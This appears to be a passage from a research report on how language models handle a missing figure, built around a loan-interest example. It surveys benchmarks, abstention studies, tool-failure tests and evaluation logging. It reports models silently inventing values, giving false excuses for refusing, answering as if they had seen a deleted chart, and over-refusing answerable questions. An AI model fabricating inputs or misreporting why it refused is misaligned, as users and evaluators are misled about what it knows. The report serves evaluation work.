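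AA-Omniscience instructs its grader to mark a reply "not attempted" if the model says it needs more context. The instructions give the same label to an example reply that admits ignorance and then names two people who might be the answer, one of whom is correct. By the same logic, a list of results for several values of S should earn 0. But a reply that begins "I can't calculate the exact interest" and ends with an invented total could also wrongly earn 0 instead of a penalty. The benchmark also tells models to give only the answer, without an explanation, which discourages them from offering a formula.

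FACTS Grounding is the most favourable to a conditional answer, because its judges read the whole response and check each claim against the document. The formula and the minimum would pass that check, but judges could differ on whether they satisfy a request for the interest due.

Kalai and colleagues call the division of responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", since a model can also hedge, omit a detail or ask a question. They defend the three categories only as an improvement on two.

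### Credit for naming the missing input

A test designed for missing inputs can do better by giving some refusals more credit than others. For the missing-input half, it could give 1 point for a conditional answer with the right formula, 0.5 for a refusal that names S, 0 for a bare refusal and −λ for a fabrication.

Suppose B's 95 refusals consist of 40 conditional answers, 35 refusals that name S and 20 bare refusals. B would earn 57.5 points for them instead of 95. C never names S, so its total would drop from 100 to 0. The scale removes most of the reward for blanket refusal while still giving B credit for useful replies. It also separates models that can name the missing input from those that only decline, a difference that RealFin's results showed.

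A version of C that always replies "The reference rate is missing" would earn 50 points if every question lacked a reference rate. The missing input therefore needs to vary between questions, with some lacking other items such as sales figures, leverage ratios or fee letters. The tester also has to set λ above zero, because otherwise a bare refusal and a fabrication earn the same score.

A refusal earns the half point only if the grader noted that the reply named the missing input. If two graders can't agree on which replies earned it, it is better to leave the half point out of the score and report the share of replies that named the input.

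Replies that use labelled assumptions are harder to score, because whether they are acceptable depends on the user's instructions. The tester should set in advance how much credit these replies earn under each instruction, and report them on a separate line.

### Whether to publish one score

There is a serious argument for a single score, beyond convenience. Leaderboards are sorted by one column, and developers are likely to work hardest on whatever is in it. If that column shows plain accuracy, reporting a fabrication rate further down the page may not change their priorities much. This is close to the reason Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the main benchmarks.

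A single score combines choices that readers may not share. The total for A or B depends on the penalty, the proportion of missing-input questions and the credit for a refusal, and changing any of these can change which one scores higher. The rule also penalizes every wrong figure equally. A reply that is off by $250 loses as much as one that sets S to zero and halves the bill, although the borrower would care far more about the second error.

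A total can also hide why a system failed. At λ = 1, with no credit for refusals, B scores 67. A system would also score 67 if it got 72 twins right, declined the other 28, and fabricated on 5 missing-input questions. So would a system that got 82 twins right and 10 wrong, declined the other 8, and fabricated on 5 missing-input questions. These two systems have the same total and fabrication rate, but the first needs to decline fewer twins and the second needs to calculate more accurately.

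Artificial Analysis partly separates accuracy from hallucination in its broader Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. The separate weights make the trade-off easier to see, but a model that declined every question would still get the full 5% because it would give no incorrect answers.

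For missing-input questions, the best headline gives both the fabrication rate and the share of complete twins answered correctly. These are 60% and 92% for A, 5% and 75% for B, and 0% and 0% for C. Reporting both shows that C fabricated nothing but also answered none of the complete twins correctly. The over-refusal rate, confidence intervals and raw counts can follow in a table, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

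If a leaderboard still needs a single score, the tester should choose the penalty before seeing any results, print it beside the score and include a row for a system that always declines. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, full credit for correct refusals and a penalty of 10, that system would score 100 and B would score 90.

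## How models fail when the figure is missing

Suppose a model receives Marrowby's loan agreement without the rate S, and can neither search for the rate nor ask anyone for it. If it replies "The interest is $176,250", it may have filled in 4.30% without detecting that S was missing, or it may have written "the agreement doesn't give S" in its working and then given a total anyway. The borrower sees the same reply in both cases, but helping the model detect missing figures addresses only the first failure. The second requires giving it a reason to stop once it has detected the gap.

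Three studies published between April and August 2025 help distinguish these failures, mostly using short mathematics problems. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the comparisons between models are more useful than the percentages.

### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and tests 20 models. One example closely resembles the loan. A vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give the dog. The prescription provides the rule for calculating the dose, and only the dog's weight is missing.

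The datasets cover six situations, including false premises, matters of opinion and questions that nobody can answer yet. The loan question belongs to "underspecified context", the group of questions that could be answered if the text gave more information. Many questions in this group lack much more than one figure. For three of the mathematics and science sets, the team deleted everything before the final question. The school problems in UMWP, which Sun and colleagues edited by hand, are also in this group and are closer to the loan question.

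A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was a refusal. It was instructed to count caveats, requests for clarification and separate answers for each possible reading as refusals. A conditional answer about the loan would therefore probably count, and a labelled assumption might too. The judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Its accuracy is less certain on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, because neither of those two is a reasoning model.

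The share of unanswerable questions that models declined ranged from nearly all, in a set about unknowable facts, to almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made little difference, with the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models declining at almost the same average rate.

Training for reasoning made a larger difference. The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions declined to answer 24% less often on average. They also did worse on the mathematics and science sets, although reasoning training had improved their accuracy on questions that do have answers. Their responses often supplied the missing context.

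### One deleted number

A model may easily detect that a whole document is missing but have difficulty detecting that a single number is. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of gap in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. Much like the RealFin team, they counted a premise as missing if the complete problem had exactly one valid answer and the edited problem did not.

The team made four sets of problems:

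- 50 formulas with undefined letters, such as ln(a + b);
- 300 school problems with mismatched questions, so that a story about cookies might end by asking about pencils;
- 582 school problems with one number deleted;
- 58 competition problems with one necessary fact deleted.

GPT-4o graded the responses. A response counted as a refusal only if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for it. The table gives results for the two sets of school problems. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

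| Model | Reasoning model? | Length, complete problem | Length, number deleted | Declined, number deleted | Declined, mismatched question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0% | 98.3% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 99.0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 93.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% | 88.3% |
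| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 84.3% |

Every model in the table declined far more often when the question was unrelated to the story than when the problem was missing a number. GPT-4o declined nearly all the unrelated questions but fewer than half of the problems missing one number. The loan agreement resembles the second case, since it is on the right topic and supplies every figure except S. A model's record on questions unrelated to a document may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles a missing rate.

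The low rates show that models seldom distinguished incomplete problems from complete ones. These seven rightly declined few of the complete problems (at most 1.4%), but most also answered the majority of the incomplete ones.

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the others wrote slightly less. Despite the extra working, the reasoning models rarely refused to answer. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which had the highest refusal rate in the table, so reasoning training does not always lead to this failure.

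Competition problems were harder for nearly every model. DeepSeek-R1 declined 3.8% of them and GPT-4o 15.4%. The published percentages fit a total of 52 problems, not the 58 the paper describes. With so few problems, a difference of a few points means little.

### Doubt without a refusal

The long responses help show which failure occurred. Fan and colleagues split the working of four reasoning models into steps and used GPT-4o to check each step for doubt that the problem had a solution. DeepSeek-R1's responses contained such doubt for 95.5% of the school problems with a deleted number. The doubt first appeared, on average, at about the second step. The model declined to answer only 16.5% of these problems, so at least 79% of its responses contained doubt but did not end in a refusal.

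After expressing doubt, the models tended to repeat themselves. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response on average when a number was missing, compared with about 4 times when the problem was complete. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

The models may be worse at detecting a gap than these results suggest. The doubt rates cover only problems with a missing premise, so a model that doubted every problem would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence of such indiscriminate doubt. When their judge read the working as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but it also counted more refusals on questions that had answers. The problem was worst for models such as s1, which has learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

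Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five small open models. Their prompt told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information. Even so, four of the five declined fewer than half of the unanswerable problems in the main test.

The team sorted the responses into correct refusals, invented answers and "cognitive fixation", in which a model was still working when it reached the token limit. One invented answer closely resembles the loan fabrication. The problem said that a television advertisement offered an appliance for three payments of $29.98 plus shipping, but it didn't give the shipping charge. The model made up a charge of $9.99 and used it to calculate the saving.

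Unfinished responses were more common than fabricated answers in the three models with a published breakdown. R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused 16.9% of the problems, fabricated an answer to 27.8% and did not finish 55.3%. Counting every response other than a refusal as a fabrication would give a fabrication rate of 83.1%, about three times the actual rate.

### Evidence from inside the models

Liu and colleagues interrupted a model's working at several points and asked for an answer, to test whether it had detected that the figure was missing before it failed. In more than half of the unfinished cases, at least one interruption produced a correct "I don't know". In some of the cases where the model invented an answer, it would also have declined to answer at an earlier point.

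The team then interrupted the models again and asked them to explain why the problem had no answer. Many explanations were correct, but this is weaker evidence because the request reveals that something is wrong. A model that has overlooked the missing rate may still find it when asked why the interest cannot be calculated.

Another test used the models' internal activations rather than their written output. Activations are long lists of numbers that carry information from one step of a model's processing to the next. The team trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a problem had an answer, using 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of a model's working, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing.

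The activations therefore contain information about whether a problem has an answer, but that does not prove that the model uses it. The probe may also pick up doubt written in the working, or awkward wording that the edits introduced. Even so, the results from the interruptions and the probes agree, so these models probably noticed at least some of the missing information.

Liu and colleagues used the probe to prompt a refusal. The probe checked the model's working at natural breaks. If it classified the problem as unanswerable, the system inserted a warning that information might be missing, with an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step depended on a missing value. The system also ended the working early. The table shows the effect on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

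| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Answerable problems right |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.5% → 65.0% |

Refusals rose sharply with little loss of accuracy, but most of the increase came from responses that had previously run out of tokens. Invented answers fell by much less than refusals rose. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, invented answers fell from 27.8% to 15.7%, while unfinished responses fell from 55.3% to 23.4%. For Qwen3-8B, invented answers fell only from 16.6% to 12.4%.

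When the team ended the working early without inserting the warning, invented answers became more common than with no intervention. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 16.6% to 30.3%. Cutting a model's working short may save tokens, but it can lead the model to make up a number.

The probe was trained and tested on the same kind of problem. It also worked on UMWP, where Qwen3-14B's refusals rose from 82.3% to 92.7%, but UMWP uses similar edits to school mathematics problems. Nobody has shown that such a probe would detect a missing rate in a loan agreement. It also needs access to the model's activations, which a customer who can reach the model only through a company's website doesn't have.

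### How a remembered rate fills the gap

In statistics, imputation means filling a gap in data with a likely value. If a survey lacks one person's weight, an analyst might use the average weight of similar people. Treating that value as a measurement hides the uncertainty. In multiple imputation, the analyst fills the gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the calculation each time and reports how much the results vary.

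van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, argues that a language model does something similar when its context is incomplete. A silent default is then an imputation that the reader never sees. In the loan calculation, a remembered rate could enter as follows:

1. The agreement gives the formula, and the question asks for an amount of money. To produce one, the model needs a number in place of S.
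2. Much of its training text dates from a time when SOFR was near 4.30%, so 4.30% is a likely number to follow a mention of the rate.
3. The model compares 4.30% with the 0.50% floor, adds the 2.75% margin and gets 7.05%. Every step after the invented rate is correct.
4. The final reply gives $176,250 and omits the rate behind it.

This route is plausible, but researchers have not observed it in a loan calculation. Van Buuren tested a broader prediction that a model should become more uncertain as it receives less information. The experiment used 400 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with one question about each. GPT-4o-mini received the whole passage, part of it or none of it, and answered each question ten times in one to three words.

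The experiment measured uncertainty in two ways. Confidence was the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. Entropy measured how widely the answers were spread:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers that gave answer k. If all ten agree, H is 0.

Suppose a tester asks the loan question ten times without giving S. Five replies use 4.30%, three use 3.60% and two use 5.30%. Confidence is 50%, entropy is about 1.03, and the totals range from $158,750 to $201,250. The tester can infer from this spread that the model has no reliable source for S. A borrower who asks once sees only one total, most likely $176,250, and can't tell that the answers vary.

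The results only partly matched the prediction. Entropy rose steadily as the passages got shorter. Confidence fell, but much less than accuracy. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy dropped to 5% while confidence was still 52%. With half of each passage available, entropy explained only modestly more of the variation in accuracy than confidence did, about 24% compared with 19%. Van Buuren used entropy to choose the 148 questions, so the pattern in that group is partly a result of the selection.

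The questions on which the answers did not vary are more worrying for the loan. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini gave the same correct answer every time to 54 of the 400 questions, presumably because it had memorized those answers. On 41 others, it gave the same wrong answer every time. When asked what "AFC" stands for, it kept answering "Asian Football Confederation", although the missing passage was about the American Football Conference. Similarly, ten replies that all use 4.30% have an entropy of 0 even if the rate is out of date.

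The model was limited to answers of one to three words, so it had little room to point out that the passage was missing. The experiment therefore shows how guesses vary, but it doesn't measure how often a model would guess if it could write a full reply.

### What might cause these failures

The best-supported explanation is that training on examples of reasoning can make a model decline less often. The two comparisons by Kirichenko and colleagues support this because the models in each pair share a starting point. Fan and colleagues tested it more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on only 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to formulas with undefined letters. After this training, the model gave longer responses to school problems and declined fewer of the problems that had a missing number.

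There is less evidence about training with rewards for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. After the reward stage, the model declined to answer a smaller share of unanswerable questions. On questions with missing context, however, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model learned to imitate example responses. The team suggests that those examples included too few such questions, but did not test this by adding more and retraining the model.

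Explanations of why rewards would discourage refusals are still conjecture. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards favour definite answers, much as Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores do. Fan and colleagues blame weak limits on the length of a model's reasoning. Neither Kirichenko's team nor Fan's changed the rewards and measured the result.

Letting a model reason for longer does not seem to solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy improved, but it declined no more unanswerable questions on one dataset and fewer on another. The results for o1 were mixed.

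Liu and colleagues propose that models detect the missing information but lack the confidence to act on it. In their tests, the models assigned a lower probability to "I don't know" in responses that later failed. This correlation does not establish that low confidence caused the failures. The warning does not establish it either, because it raised the models' confidence and also told them that information might be missing.

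Van Buuren suspects that softmax, the calculation that turns a model's scores for possible next words into probabilities, concentrates too much probability on the most likely answer when the input is uninformative. The paper includes no test of a model without softmax, so this explanation is also conjecture.

### Developers' tests with missing inputs

Developers sometimes test for invented answers by removing an input that the request depends on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. OpenAI deleted every chart and counted how often a model answered deceptively, for example as if it had seen the chart. OpenAI o3 did so in 87% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 9%.

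OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by removing important content from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The large improvement suggests that a developer can teach a model to report a missing input, although the two models also differ in other ways. On AbstentionBench, which covers many more kinds of gap, the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. This may be because the training helped most with gaps like those it included, or because a missing chart is easier to notice than a missing fact.

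Later models did not improve steadily. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer". The model followed the format instead of saying that it had no image.

The same conflict could arise with the loan if a company that feeds replies into accounting software tells the model to return only a dollar amount. The model could not then reply "The agreement does not state S" without breaking that instruction. Evaluators should therefore ask the loan question both with and without such an instruction. Companies can avoid the conflict by having their software accept either an amount or the name of a missing input.

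OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for further information much less often than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. This made its replies more precise when the user had already said enough, but OpenAI lists weaker requests for context "when information may be missing" among the model's main weaknesses. The overall HealthBench score barely changed, from 63.3% for GPT-5.2 to 62.6% for GPT-5.4, so it is little guide to how much the handling of missing information changed.

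## When the model can look up the figure or ask for it

Most of the tests described so far gave the model no way to obtain the missing figure. Many assistants can search the web, query a database or ask the user, and this changes which reply is correct. If a working tool could return S, a model that only replies "The agreement does not state S" has over-refused, because it could have answered the question.

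### The loan question under four conditions

Suppose Marrowby's agreement takes S from the rate published for 1 June 2026, the first day of the loan period, and the model has a tool that returns the rate for a given date. In the last row of the table, Quillon Bank instead sets S and sends it to Marrowby in a private notice.

| Condition | What the model receives | Correct action | Mistake to look for |
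|---|---|---|---|
| The rate tool works | 4.30% for 1 June 2026 | Answer $176,250, with the rate, its date and its source | Giving only the formula, or asking the user for S |
| The tool returns an error | A timeout message | Try again, then try another source; if both fail, give the formula and the minimum and report the failed lookup | Any single total given as the interest due |
| The tool returns the wrong date | 3.60% for 1 May 2026 | Request the rate for 1 June again; if that fails, present $158,750 only as the result at May's rate | $158,750 given as the interest due |
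| Only the user knows S | Nothing, because S is in the notice | Ask for the S in the notice, then finish the calculation | Finding a similar public rate and using it |

Using the wrong date is probably the easiest failure to miss, because the call succeeds and returns a believable rate. To catch it, the model has to compare the date in the response with the date in the agreement. When only the user knows S, a model that asks for it well but never reaches $176,250 has still failed the user.

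If the user has limited the model to the agreement, it should leave the rate tool alone.

### When the tool fails

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does when a lookup returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as the balance of a bank account or the stock of a product. The systems and values were fictional, so the model could not know the answers and had to call a tool. Every call, including retries, returned the same prepared, unusable response.

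The tool failed in eight ways. In two, it reported an error. In the other six, it reported success, but the value was redacted, garbled, out of date, cut off or missing.

A judge model sorted the replies into four groups. An honest report withheld the value and gave the failed lookup as the reason. A fabrication presented a value without a warning, whether the model had invented it ("$4,182.30"), copied it from a garbled lookup result ("#Zx!!") or read missing data as zero. An unfaithful refusal withheld the value but gave a false reason, such as a lack of permission. A hedged reply gave a value with a warning, and only one of the 5,111 replies did this. The team's "dishonest" rate combines fabrications with unfaithful refusals.

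The table shows this rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 requests within the tool's stated purpose. The deployment prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, while the neutral prompt did not mention tool results.

| Response from the tool | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success, value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Success, value garbled | 16.3% | 23.3% |
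| Success, value out of date or unavailable | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Success, needed field absent | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Success, no data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Success, response cut off | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| All | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Under the deployment prompt, the model was never dishonest in the 172 cases where the tool reported an error. Almost all the dishonest replies in the other cases were fabrications. For the loan, this suggests that a timeout is less dangerous than a response that looks successful but contains the wrong date or no rate.

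The 45.3% fabrication rate is less alarming than it looks, because a reply that gives an account balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication even though nobody would act on it. The published rates do not separate these copied placeholders from invented numbers. An out-of-date rate used in a calculation is a bigger problem because readers can't see it in the total, and the same is true of an empty result that the model treats as zero.

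The paper gives rates under both prompts only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fabricated in 8.4% of cases under the neutral prompt and 14.0% under the deployment prompt. For three other models, it gives only the increase between the two prompts, which was 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b. All four are older models, and the requests involved looking up a value, not calculating with it.

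Developers often build agents with ready-made toolkits that come with their own prompts. Sethi and colleagues examined nine of these toolkits and found that none of the prompts included instructions for what to do when a tool failed. With the prompt from one of them, smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated in 12.1% of cases. The rates were 24.6% for CrewAI and 13.0% for LlamaIndex, but the team measured these with a different procedure, so they are not directly comparable with the smolagents rate.

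Retrying never helped in these tests, so a model lost nothing by giving up early. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested the opposite case by adding faults to the tools in 1,106 tasks but always leaving a way to reach the right answer, such as retrying, switching tools or cross-checking. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 45.3%. On tasks with timeouts and similar failures, they completed 45.7% and 35.8%. An honest failure report and an invented answer both count as equally wrong, so the score measures persistence rather than honesty.

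A loan test should therefore include a tool that fails once and then works, to check whether the model retries, and one that never works, to check whether it invents a rate when it has no way to get one.

### Facts in a customer's records

Sometimes the missing input is in a database that the model can query, but nothing in the question indicates that the input matters. In their third study, Yadav and colleagues gave an agent tools for looking up an investor's profile, holdings, fund prices and facts about the funds. The agent then answered two questions about selling a holding, and each answer depended on one fact in the profile.

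One case was the debt-fund sale by an investor living outside India. An agent that treated the investor as an Indian resident would leave out the tax withheld and overstate the payment by Rs. 16,484. In the other case, the investor lived in India and had already made Rs. 60,000 of taxable gains that year, which used up part of a tax exemption. An agent that left out the earlier gains would calculate the tax as Rs. 18,345 instead of Rs. 26,145.

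The team chose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 for the main experiments because both had failed in exploratory runs. Because the experiments covered only two cases and two models selected this way, the results illustrate how an agent can fail but can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

When the team removed the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the residency was missing, a silent default like using a remembered value of S. In the 15 runs where it read the profile, it filled in a residency field with "resident".

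When the profile contained the deciding fact, the design of the tools strongly affected whether Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for it. The model fetched the fact in 2 of 10 runs with no prompting and in 1 of 10 when a tool description mentioned it. When a tool argument or a one-line checklist required the fact, the model fetched it in 10 of 10 runs. If the requirement named the deciding fact, the model also answered correctly every time. If the requirement was for unrelated facts, the model opened the profile but got the non-resident case right in at most one of five runs.

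A required field therefore makes the model fetch a fact that exists, but the model may make one up if the fact is missing. Allowing "unknown" as a value would let the model mark it as missing instead, though the study did not test this.

A model can fetch a fact and still not use it. In all 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro fetched the investor's non-resident status, but in 14 it repeated a figure from a calculation tool that assumed the investor was a resident. A loan calculator with a built-in rate could cause the same error. The model might fetch a rate of 4.30% and then report a total the calculator had worked out at 3.60%.

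With a checklist, GPT-4.1 fetched the deciding fact in all 10 runs but never answered correctly. In the non-resident case, it could state the 30% withholding rate when asked, but it applied the rate only if explicitly asked for the amount after tax. In the other case, it used a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024. Putting the current rule in the prompt raised its correct answers from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. When a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, GPT-4.1 repeated the outdated result in all five runs.

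The newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did much better. They fetched the deciding fact without being required to and answered correctly in all 20 final runs, ten for each model. With so few runs, the true failure rate on these two cases could still be as high as 16%. The profile contained the fact in these runs, so the results don't show whether the newer models would say so if it were missing.

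### Values invented inside a tool call

Suppose a model has a calculator that requires the principal, margin, number of days and S, but no tool for finding S. It can enter 4.30% for S from memory, and the calculator will return $176,250. A grader who traces only the total will find that it came from a tool, and will miss the invented value of S in the call's arguments.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models avoid such calls. Of its 3,652 questions, 1,062 lack a value that the right tool requires. For each of these, the team took a request that a tool could handle, picked one required value and had a language model rewrite the request without it. The model under test can answer directly, call the tool, ask for the value or say that it can't answer. A direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs live data, a database or some other tool.

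On a sample of 300 questions covering all the situations, GPT-4-Turbo chose the right kind of response 64.3% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%. Among the open models, the Qwen and xLAM families asked for a missing value more than half the time but still often called the tool with a made-up one. These models are now old, so the design of the test is more useful than the scores.

Developers more often cite the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models make valid tool calls and whether they can abstain from making one. One category leaves out a value that a call needs. Ross and colleagues object that, when information is missing, the leaderboard checks only whether the model makes a call, not what it does instead. A model that didn't call the calculator but wrote "S is 4.30%" in its reply would pass that check.

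Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for open models from April 2026. Qwen3-235B scored 58.5% on the ordinary tasks and 35% on those with a missing value, while AgenticQwen-30B-A3B scored 60% and 29%. These second-hand figures need checking against the original results. Both models failed at least 40% of the tasks even when nothing was missing, so the scores don't measure how often the models invent a missing value.

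### Choosing the right question

If no tool can supply the value, the model has to work out what to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested this in *QuestBench* with problems that lack exactly one value. They treat a problem as a set of variables linked by rules, with one target to solve for. A variable is "sufficient" if learning its value would determine the target. In the loan question, S and the total yearly rate are each sufficient. The principal is not, because the model already has it and still can't calculate the interest.

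Asked to pick a question from a list, OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 91.3% of school mathematics problems, but in only 49.9% of logic puzzles and 42.3% of puzzles about stacking blocks. The mathematics problems had between three and four options on average, compared with about 38 in the logic puzzles, and needed shorter chains of reasoning. The simple loan question is closer to the mathematics problems, but a loan whose margin depends on a leverage ratio, which depends on debt and earnings, would need a longer chain.

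Models that could solve a complete problem could not always choose the right question when something was missing. When the team kept only the logic puzzles that each model could solve with nothing missing, the models were hardly any better at choosing what to ask. A correct answer to the complete loan question is therefore weak evidence that a model will ask for S when the rate is missing.

The list makes the task easier than a real conversation, because the correct question is already on it. A borrower's assistant has to come up with "What is the S in your notice?" by itself. Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models.

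### Using the user's answer

Asking a good question helps only if the model uses the reply. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) tested the whole exchange with 173 ambiguous questions about company filings, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese. One question is about Meta's operating income, which the filing gives as $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps division. The team recorded an "intended" reading and a "default" reading for each question, and only the intended one earned credit.

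A hidden note specified the intended reading without stating the answer. Before answering, the model could search the filing and question a simulated user who had the note and could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In a separate condition, the model received the note and a passage containing both figures.

| Model | Search only | Search and questions | Intended reading supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
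| GPT-5 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.3% | 11.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35.8% | 28.9% | 91.9% |

When models had to ask for the intended reading, the best score on the full set was 28.9%. The three GPT models scored 93% to 95% when they were given that reading. In a smaller trial of only 50 test questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 44% when it asked for clarification and 46% when it didn't.

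The wide gap is partly due to the design. Searching could not show which reading the user meant, because the retrieved passage contained both figures. Half the questions had at least four plausible readings, and a yes-or-no answer may rule out only some of them. A model that ended the conversation with another question scored zero, the same as one that gave the wrong figure.

The low scores are not fabrication rates, because many failures did not involve a made-up figure. GPT-4o asked questions in 99% of cases, with an average of 4.7 questions. In 87% of its errors, it declined to commit to an answer after the user had replied, for example by asking for the exact period. GPT-5-mini kept asking open questions that the user could not answer with yes or no. Even when the team let the user answer such questions in full, GPT-5-mini got none of 50 right.

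The search-only condition is closer to a test of whether the model silently assumes a default. In that condition, GPT-4o gave the default reading in 37.0% of cases and the intended one in 12.1%. When it could ask questions, it mostly replaced wrong readings with no answer. The default reading fell to 6.4%, but correct answers also fell, to 4.6%.

Two people with financial knowledge also found the task hard, getting 30% of 50 items right when they could ask one question per item. Some of the labels are debatable. In the Meta example, the default is the division's income, although most people who ask for a company's operating income probably mean the whole company's.

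These users only had to choose between available figures, but a model could fail in the same way after a borrower supplies S. When the model asks for S, a test of the loan question should supply 4.30% and check whether the next reply gives $176,250. The simulated user should answer open questions, because no borrower would limit the model to yes-or-no questions such as "Is it above 4%?"

### What the logs need to contain

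"S is 4.30%, so the interest is $176,250" could follow a successful lookup or a failed one, or the model may never have looked. The reply alone can't tell an evaluator which of these happened, so a test with tools should save:

- the description of each tool, including the fields it requires;
- every call in order, with its arguments;
- every raw response, with its status, date and units;
- every message from the user;
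- the final reply.

The evaluator should record the order of events because a model might enter 4.30% in a calculator before any tool has returned that rate. The evaluator should also keep each tool's raw response, since a summary may leave out the date. For live web searches, this includes saving the page as the model received it, because the site may later change the figure.

A grader can use the tool descriptions to judge whether a refusal such as "This tool does not cover that rate" is true or an excuse. Sethi and colleagues excluded 336 requests from their main results because the data requested fell outside the tool's stated purpose, which makes such a refusal truthful. Their judge had labelled some of these refusals as false excuses, but a human reviewer checked a sample of ten of those labels and rejected them all.

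Even with complete logs, a correct total doesn't show whether the model used the tool's rate or a memorized one if both are 4.30%. A tester can tell which it used by having the tool return a less familiar rate, such as 4.37%, which gives interest of $178,000.

| What the log shows | Final reply | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The rate tool returned 4.37% | $178,000 | The model fetched the rate and used it |
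| The rate tool returned 4.37% | $176,250 | The model fetched the rate but used another |
| No lookup | $176,250 | Silent default |
| No lookup; the model entered 4.30% in the calculator | $176,250 | Silent default, hidden in a tool call |
| The rate tool returned an error every time | $176,250 | Fabrication after a tool failure |
| The rate tool returned an error every time | The formula, the minimum and a note that the lookup failed | Correct conditional answer |

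The second row matches what Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the investor's residency. Yadav and colleagues could identify that failure because they scored the runs with code that read the tool logs as well as the final figures. They also recommend that financial assistants record the facts and rule version they use, but did not test this recommendation.

Another check is to run the question again with a different rate. If the tool returns 3.91% instead of 4.37%, the total should fall from $178,000 to $166,500. If the total stays the same, the model is getting its rate from somewhere else, even if it called the tool both times.

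## Reducing fabrication without refusing too much

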